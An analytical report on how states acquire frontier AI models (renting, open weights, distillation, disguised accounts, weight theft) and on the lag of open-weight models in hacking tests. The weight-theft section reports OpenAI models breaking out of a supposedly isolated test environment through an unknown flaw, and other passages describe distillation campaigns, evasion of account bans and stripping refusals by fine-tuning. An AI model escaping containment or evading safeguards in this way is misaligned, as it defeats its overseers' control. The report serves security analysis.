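# The spread of generative AI models among governments and the balance of power between states

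## What does it mean for a state to have a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose generative models at a given date. In late 2026, such models can write and check software, translate, sort through many documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Intelligence services, armed forces and the people who defend public networks can use these abilities. A few companies in the United States and China make nearly all the models that have them, and governments elsewhere have to rent, download, copy or steal the ones they use.

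How states get these models matters for the strategic balance, meaning one state's ability, relative to another's, to coerce, resist coercion, spy and keep its own secrets. Because the balance is relative, a model that makes every country's hackers and network defenders twice as productive may leave it roughly unchanged. The balance probably shifts if only one side can use a model, or if one side can take it away from the other.

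### Weights, training and inference

A generative model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model text, code and images, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. Further rounds of training then reward the model for solving problems, following instructions and refusing some requests. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, working together for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. It needs the same sort of chips, in smaller numbers for any one user, for as long as the use continues. Compute means the computing power used for training or inference.

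Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a developer's biggest decision about access is whether to publish the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them and sells use of the model as a service, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, run and alter. Users usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on their own data. A ministry might fine-tune a model to handle the national language, and someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

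### Renting, holding and making

A government can rent access to a frontier model, hold the model's weights, or be able to build the next one. People describe all three as "having" AI, but the three differ greatly in who can watch the government's work and who can stop it.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that almost every state other than the United States and China rents frontier capability through programming interfaces and cloud services. The developer or a cloud company runs the machines that process each request, so the developer can see the work unless a contract or technical arrangement prevents it. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and attributed the group to Chinese state sponsorship. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow two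 terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied financial messaging and internet infrastructure. A state at the hub of a network can monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

A US government demand has already led to foreign users being cut off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody, including customers who reached them through other companies' clouds. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. There is less evidence about monitoring. Anthropic was policing its own service, and the idea that Washington or Beijing could demand the same view of an ally's queries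 is an inference from the power each has over companies on its soil. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that companies could also cut weaker states off themselves in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

A government that holds a model's weights and runs them on its own machines doesn't send its questions to anyone else, so outsiders ordinarily can't see them, and nobody can revoke its copy of the model. If it runs the weights in a foreign company's data centre, that company may be able to see some of its activity and can shut the model off. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers government-backed AI projects outside the two leading countries and draws a similar distinction. It excludes contracts for off-the-shelf access unless they add to domestic capability.

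Holding a model's weights does not give a state access to the next version. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose their starting point build on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. Those governments depend on Meta's willingness to keep publishing new models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that Meta found its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, was also signalling a more closed approach. A company's open models can rank far below its closed ones. On Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers, Meta's best closed model was third in mid-November 2026 and its best openly licensed one was 126th.

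Hardware is another weak point. Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That seems a little too strong. Chips that have already been delivered generally keep working after a dispute with the United States, whereas access to a rented model can be cut off the same day. A country with its own chips and model faces problems later, when the chips wear out or the model falls behind.

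A state that can make frontier models does not have to wait for others to release them. However, Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that capable models are difficult to hide because their developers rely on very large data centres. A rival can probably see that a training effort exists, though not what it produces. No foreign official can switch the effort off, but suppliers can withhold the inputs it needs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and CNAS doubts that any country, including the United States, can control all the inputs. China is more exposed than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia.

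Many countries can make some kind of model. A South Korean consortium with government backing trained A.X K1 from scratch in about 73 days, using 1,536 chips at the peak, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski give 100,000 chips as the working unit at the frontier. About 40% of the national model projects that CNAS tracks now start from scratch, because governments worry about losing their foreign suppliers. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. These weaker models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A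 government that wants to keep its data secret may be better served by a weaker domestic model than by a stronger foreign one.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A frontier model is far easier to copy than an atomic bomb, and in this respect strong encryption is a better precedent for how it could spread from a few states to many. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large plants to produce and which inspectors can account for by the kilogram. A model's weights need no rare material, and copying them costs almost nothing. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. The attempt failed, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, because the knowledge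 spread through academic publication and open-source software, and Washington had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

A copied model also goes out of date quickly. In a September 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's *Models*, a database that scores models across many tests, the ten best were all closed-weight, and the oldest of them dated from 5 March that year. A warhead from 1960 would still destroy a city, however good the other side's newer warheads are. An old model also keeps the abilities it had at release, but in espionage and network defence much of its value depends on which models the other side is using. For example, a flaw it finds in a widely used program is of little use if a newer model found it a month earlier and the vendor fixed it.

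A model file can't be run without chips. One researcher can get by with a few, but an intelligence service that wants to run thousands of copies around the clock needs a data centre. Kembery, drawing on work by Sastry and colleagues, describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that governments can find it, keep others from using it and count it. This makes chips the closest thing AI has to fissile material, though the comparison is loose because ordinary businesses use millions of the same chips, and a state can rent time on chips abroad without importing any.

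A shift in the balance of power is also harder to detect with AI models than with nuclear weapons. Nuclear states draw influence from weapons they hope never to fire, and a test explosion reveals a new nuclear state to the world. States use AI models every day, mostly out of sight, and no comparable event shows when a state has gained a new capability.

### Two countries, ten companies

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China the producer states. Every other state is to some degree a dependent state, one that gets frontier capability only from developers abroad. Citing CNAS, they report that the producer states control about 90% of the compute behind frontier AI and that developers in those two countries made all fifty of the highest-ranked models.

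The evidence supports the figure for models. The August 2026 version of CNAS's own page uses the more careful "virtually all" and cites the Arena ranking. In mid-November 2026, American companies accounted for 41 of Arena's top fifty models and Chinese companies for the other nine. The highest-placed model from any other country, by France's Mistral, came 121st. Ten companies, five from each country, made all fifty. Arena's ranking is based on votes on everyday chat, which are a poor guide to skill at espionage or intrusion, and many of the entries are versions of the same model. It therefore shows who makes leading models, but not much about what a spy could do with them. Seven of the fifty have open licences, and all seven are Chinese. This is awkward for dependent states, because a government that wants to hold the weights of a top-fifty model without stealing them or striking a private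 deal has to get them from China.

The 90% figure is less well supported. CNAS's footnote leads to an Epoch AI estimate that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in AI computing clusters and China had 15%. Its dataset covered only about 10 to 20% of the global total. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate based on customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, for a combined share of about 82%.

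The shares change again if compute is counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total, according to another Epoch estimate. Five American companies own 71%, counting their chips anywhere in the world. "Between 80 and 90%" is a fair summary of how much compute is located in the United States and China combined, but on the October estimate the United States has about seven times as much as China.

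In 2023, when frontier models were new to most governments, Foreign Policy's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* asked whether AI would concentrate power in a few hands, as nuclear weapons did, or spread widely, as smartphones have. A year later, Kembery described two similar possibilities, a "Big Compute" paradigm and a "Proliferation" paradigm. Both have since come about. Very few developers make frontier models, while closely related models are free to download. Smartphones were perhaps always a mixed example, since billions of people own one but two American companies control nearly all the operating systems.

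Informed people disagree about which of the two developments matters more for the balance of power between states. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), is more hopeful for dependent states. It argues that open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months, and that a country can get "strategically sufficient" capability without building frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that a trailing capability is "a floor, not parity", because attackers improve too. Segal raises the possibility that models will speed up AI research itself and leave the middle powers permanently behind.

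Much of the disagreement is about how much a state's power to coerce, resist, spy and keep secrets depends on the last few months of AI progress. If a somewhat older model is good enough for most of these tasks, the spread of model weights should narrow the gap in power between states. If the tasks require the newest models and the chips to run them in bulk, the advantage stays with the producer states and whomever they choose to supply.

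## By what routes can a government obtain one?

A government can train a frontier model, buy access to one, or download a model whose developer has published the weights. It can also train its own model on a foreign model's answers, use a foreign service through accounts that hide its identity, or steal the weights. Only training and theft can give it a frontier model that no foreign supplier can switch off.

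### Training its own

A budget large enough to train a frontier model soon becomes too small. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated the hardware and energy cost of each leading model's final training run, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. It found that this cost had multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a steeper Epoch AI figure of 3.5 times a year since 2020. If costs keep rising at the slower rate, a budget that pays for a whole frontier run today will pay for about a sixth of one in two years, or about a twelfth at the faster rate.

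Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training programme will cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, rising to between one and three billion per model by late 2027. These figures come partly from a consultancy, and developers rarely publish their costs, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars to build and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. An established developer spreads that cost over successive runs, but a newcomer has to buy or rent the whole cluster before its first run. It also has to hire researchers, who account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and wait for power and cooling equipment, which can take years to arrive.

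Matching an older model is much cheaper. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. But by Woodward and Rogoyski's own figures, a year of better methods cuts the compute by a factor of only about 2.8. A model that cost $300 million last year would still cost more than $100 million, and the state would need people who know how to train it. Their conclusion that a determined state can always build last year's model therefore seems optimistic for most states.

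### Buying access

Most governments buy access to a model because they can start using it within days. They usually pay for each token, or word fragment, that the model processes or generates. They get answers from a frontier model, but the developer decides when to change or retire it. The developer or its government can also cut off access overnight, as events in June 2026 showed.

A licensed private deployment gives the buyer a little more control. The supplier installs the model on machines in the customer's building, or in a data centre reserved for that customer. Since 2025, for example, Google has sold a version of its Gemini models for servers with no internet connection, and named Singaporean government agencies among the early customers. The supplier can't see the questions put to a disconnected machine or switch it off remotely. However, the customer normally can't copy or alter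 the weights, and depends on the supplier for repairs, new versions and licence renewals. Arranging a deployment probably takes months, and the government pays for servers as well as the licence.

Developers have reason to be careful about whom they trust with copies of their models. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

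### Downloading open weights

A government can download the weights of an open model for free. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours at one gigabit per second. The government then needs chips, electricity and engineers to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system able to serve government departments and critical infrastructure costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a model for a national language or a specific field adds single-digit millions.

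Nobody can take back a downloaded copy of a model, but a producer state could press websites to stop distributing it, or forbid its own companies and those of its allies to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the files and the machines to run them, and not to count on downloading the files again later.

The government also inherits choices that the developer made in training. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that accounts it traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A foreign ministry running a model trained this way could try to correct it by fine-tuning, but it would first have to notice the problem, which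 nobody can do by reading the trillions of numbers that make up the model.

### Distilling a foreign model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce them. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable, because a student trained only on final answers has to learn for itself how to reach them. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

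The answers cost little compared with a frontier training run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the average answer has 2,000 tokens and the developer charges $15 per million tokens, a plausible price for a strong model, sixteen million answers would cost about $480,000. Long coding sessions might cost ten times as much. But the sixteen million answers contain only 32 billion tokens, whereas the initial training of a large model uses trillions. Distillation can improve a model that is already fairly good, but the state still needs a developer with the chips and skill to make one.

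American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation throughout 2026. The most detailed company report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that accounts operated by Alibaba's Qwen team had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, TechSpot reported. That averages about 26 conversations per day for each of the 25,000 accounts. A busy programmer might have as many, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot individually.

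Other developers reported much smaller numbers. Lawfare, a security and law site, reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, accused people linked to Moonshot of leading a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, gives a total of 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts. These counts are a poor guide to how much each company gained, since a record of a model's reasoning may be far more useful for training another model than an ordinary answer.

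The US government made its own accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, issued a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation that named no companies. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development work. They also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that Beijing directed them.

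China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge against Moonshot. Its spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The spokesperson also pointed to the very short interval between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones, presumably to argue that it left too little time for copying. CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was common in both countries. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

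The evidence that Chinese companies collected answers on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and in some cases heard from other companies that had seen the same activity. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and its post contains no records that an outsider could check. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

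The claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 from Fable's answers is weaker. Kratsios gave no evidence for it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time. The June shutdown of Fable had ended only about two weeks before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. But a company can start collecting answers quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) credited Moonshot's own technical innovations, and both explanations could be partly right.

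A distilled model may lack abilities that safeguards block in the model it was distilled from. British and American government institutes tested K3 on writing exploits, code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. It scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models with their safeguards disabled. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so a company distilling Claude would get few such answers. If so, the protection may not last long. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Mythos model in hacking ability, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

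Collecting the answers takes weeks, and training on them takes longer. A developer can ban the accounts it detects, but it can't retrieve the answers already given or revoke the student model's weights. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in June US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. A smaller state can avoid bans by distilling an open-weight model on its own machines, if the licence allows it, though the teacher model will usually be weaker.

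### Using disguised or resold accounts

A government may just want to use a foreign model whose developer would refuse it as a customer. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China, but a large grey market supplies it to Chinese users. Lawfare describes intermediaries who register accounts in bulk, handle payments and get customers past identity checks, sometimes by recruiting people in low-income countries to complete the checks in person. Customers connect through relay services known as transfer stations. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found such services operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, GitHub and Telegram.

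Buying access through middlemen is quick and often costs less than paying the developer. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes deep discounts and lists distillation (training one model on another's outputs) among the middlemen's activities. A customer's questions may therefore end up in someone else's training data. A dishonest seller could also pass off a weaker model as the one advertised.

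Buying access through a reseller is a bad way to handle secrets, because both the reseller and the developer may be able to read the requests. An intelligence service that sets up its own false accounts avoids the reseller, but the developer may still be able to read what it sends. Anthropic caught the group behind the 2025 intrusion campaign from its requests.

A developer can close an account at any time, but that may not keep a determined customer out. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. In their September advisory, the three agencies suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. A government using the same relay as a distiller, or an ordinary customer suspected by mistake, could then receive bad answers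 for months without knowing it.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who gets the weights of a closed frontier model can run it without the developer's filters or fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. The thief does not automatically get the software that runs the model efficiently, or the methods that produced it. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, Chinese companies with access to unreleased American models could distil them into smaller, cheaper ones. They could do this on their own machines, where the developer could not stop them by banning accounts, and possibly before the original went on sale.

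*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is still the usual starting point for judging how hard it would be to steal a model's weights. It sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Category | Attacker | Approximate upper limit for one operation |
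|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state cyber agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

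"Securing AI Model Weights" then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop most operations by attackers in the category with the same number. To get beyond the basic levels, it has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people near them, watch for disloyal employees and pay skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. For SL5, the paper proposed isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A 1.4-terabyte file could leave through a ten-gigabit connection in about 19 minutes. At one megabyte per second it would take 16 days, which would give the developer far longer to notice. The paper judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would need government help to reach it.

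There is little public evidence on how well developers meet these levels in 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its strongest model, but said they did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts them closer to SL3 than to SL4. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended SL4 for a model able to automate AI research, but that doesn't show that anyone has built the defences. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that a leading developer had misjudged how well it had sealed off its own systems, although breaking out of a test environment is different from breaking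 in to steal weights.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful thief would keep quiet. Theft of other AI secrets does reach the courts. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for allegedly stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

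### What it takes to run a copy

A government that has downloaded or stolen a set of weights has to fit them into the memory of its chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fit on ten chips.

The weights would leave only about 10 gigabytes free on those ten chips, and a model also needs working memory to hold intermediate results as it processes text. Chips like these usually come in servers of eight, and one server has only 1,128 gigabytes. In practice, then, the government needs two servers, which together have 2,256 gigabytes and leave 856 for working memory. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would preserve more precision, but the weights would then need 20 chips, or three servers in practice.

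Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster work out at $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including the surrounding equipment. On that basis, two servers with 16 chips in total draw 21 to 29 kilowatts and cost $480,000 to $800,000, which almost any government could afford.

Running a thousand separate copies would take 16,000 chips, which would cost $480 million to $800 million. Ten thousand copies would take 160,000 chips, more than a frontier training cluster contains.

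One pair of servers can work on many tasks at once, so an operator would not need a separate copy of the model for each task. The number of tasks depends on how long the documents are and how quickly the answers are needed. If a pair can handle 50 tasks, each with about 17 gigabytes of working memory, an intelligence service running 10,000 tasks around the clock would need 200 pairs, or 3,200 chips. They would cost roughly $100 million to $160 million and draw 4 to 6 megawatts. A medium-sized state could manage that, but it is about twice as many chips as the South Korean consortium used to train A.X K1.

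The table compares the six routes, with costs given only as rough orders of magnitude.

| Route | What the government ends up with | Cost | What else it needs | Time | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training its own | Its own weights, and the skill to make the next version | Hundreds of millions of dollars per frontier model; billions for the cluster | Chips, power, data, researchers | Years to prepare; weeks or months for the run | Nobody, for a finished model; chip suppliers can delay the next |
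| Buying access | Answers; with a private deployment, a copy it can't normally alter | Fees for use, or a licence plus servers | A willing supplier | Days; probably months for a private deployment | The developer, the cloud company or their government |
| Downloading open weights | A copy it can run and alter | Nothing for the file; about half a million dollars or more for servers | Chips, power, engineers | Hours for the file; longer to set up a service | Nobody, for that copy; the developer can keep back the next version |
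| Distilling a foreign model | Its own weights, with some of the teacher's abilities | Perhaps hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars for answers, plus training | A capable model to start from, chips, researchers | Weeks to collect answers, then further training | The developer can ban accounts, but can't revoke the result |
| Using disguised or resold accounts | Answers that it can't fully trust | Often less than the official price | An intermediary or false identities | Probably days or less | The developer or the reseller, though new accounts may restore access |
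| Stealing weights | A copy of a closed model, without the developer's filters | Up to about $10 million for a standard state operation; up to $1 billion for a top-priority one | Skilled intruders or an insider, then chips and software | Months to years | Nobody, once it has the file |

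## How far behind the frontier are the models anyone can download?

A government that downloads the best open-weight model gets roughly the capabilities that the best closed models had a few months earlier. Estimates made since 2025 of this delay range from three to ten months, and most of those from 2026 fall between four and eight.

### How to measure a lag

To measure how far an open-weight model lags, testers give it the same tasks as a series of older closed models. The lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first closed model that did at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to an index of general ability kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

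The strongest closed model in the same snapshot, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months measures how quickly an open model caught up with an earlier frontier, not how hard the remaining nine points are to gain or how long the next open model will need to gain them. The measure is also coarse because frontier models come out weeks or months apart, so an open model that scores slightly lower may match only a closed model several months older.

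CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US government using a method from the statistics of school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then draws trend lines through the best American and Chinese models. On its ability scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

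### The main estimates

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's comparison used nine sets of tests in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with each field weighted equally. DeepSeek scored 800 points, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, while the newly released GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

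Epoch AI's figures for general ability are lower. In October 2025 it found that the best open models trailed by an average of three months on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. For the first months of 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or eight points on the index. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so open models look further behind in points than in months.

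*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, taking programs apart and breaking ciphers. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, and eight need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

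The institute also used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole intrusion. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out slightly less than seven months earlier. AISI combined this with the result on short tasks to get its headline figure of a four- to seven-month lag. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

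The headline fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. On the range "The Last Ones", DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. When a model gets stuck on one, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has trouble sustaining long tasks.

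Open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if success depended partly on luck, but not if the model always got stuck at the same step.

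The institute next tested a stronger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI announced it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it on three new ranges with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. The new ranges have some ordinary defences. On the first, every machine runs antivirus software and the weaker login methods are off, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

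Kimi completed the whole attack on the first range in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Kimi also completed a harder version once, and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, "Zero Energy", but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Ten attempts are too few to rank Kimi and Mythos 5. Kimi's true success rate on the first range could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from 3% to 56%. It is reasonable to call the two models "comparable", but the results would also fit a fairly large difference in either direction.

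Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the institute did not have to trick or alter it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data to limit the model's skills. A successful run cost about $42 on average. If failed runs cost about the same, a success rate of three in ten means each success cost about $140, which is still trivial for a government. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* points out that the ranges have no human defenders, no cloud services and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the two models would not necessarily do as well against a well-defended network.

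Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published about five months after. It may have caught up suddenly. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the new model is the July model, Kimi K3, with further training. A joint British and American test in July had found K3 well behind the leading models. The two models were tested differently, so the results don't measure the improvement exactly, but they suggest that a developer can close much of a gap in about three months without training a new model from scratch.

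Epoch AI's latest estimate is also about hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber tests, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Tester and date | Open models | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
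| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best at each date | General ability | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best at each date | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Whole intrusions | About 4, or 5 from the publication of the weights |

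Users with little hardware wait longer for a frontier-level model they can run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, according to its summary in *Open-weight models*.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the ones it reported, and a developer can train its model towards well-known public tests, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data. CAISI included two tests with private questions. On one, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On the other, which involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. On a public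 set of competition mathematics problems, they were almost level, at 97% and 100%.

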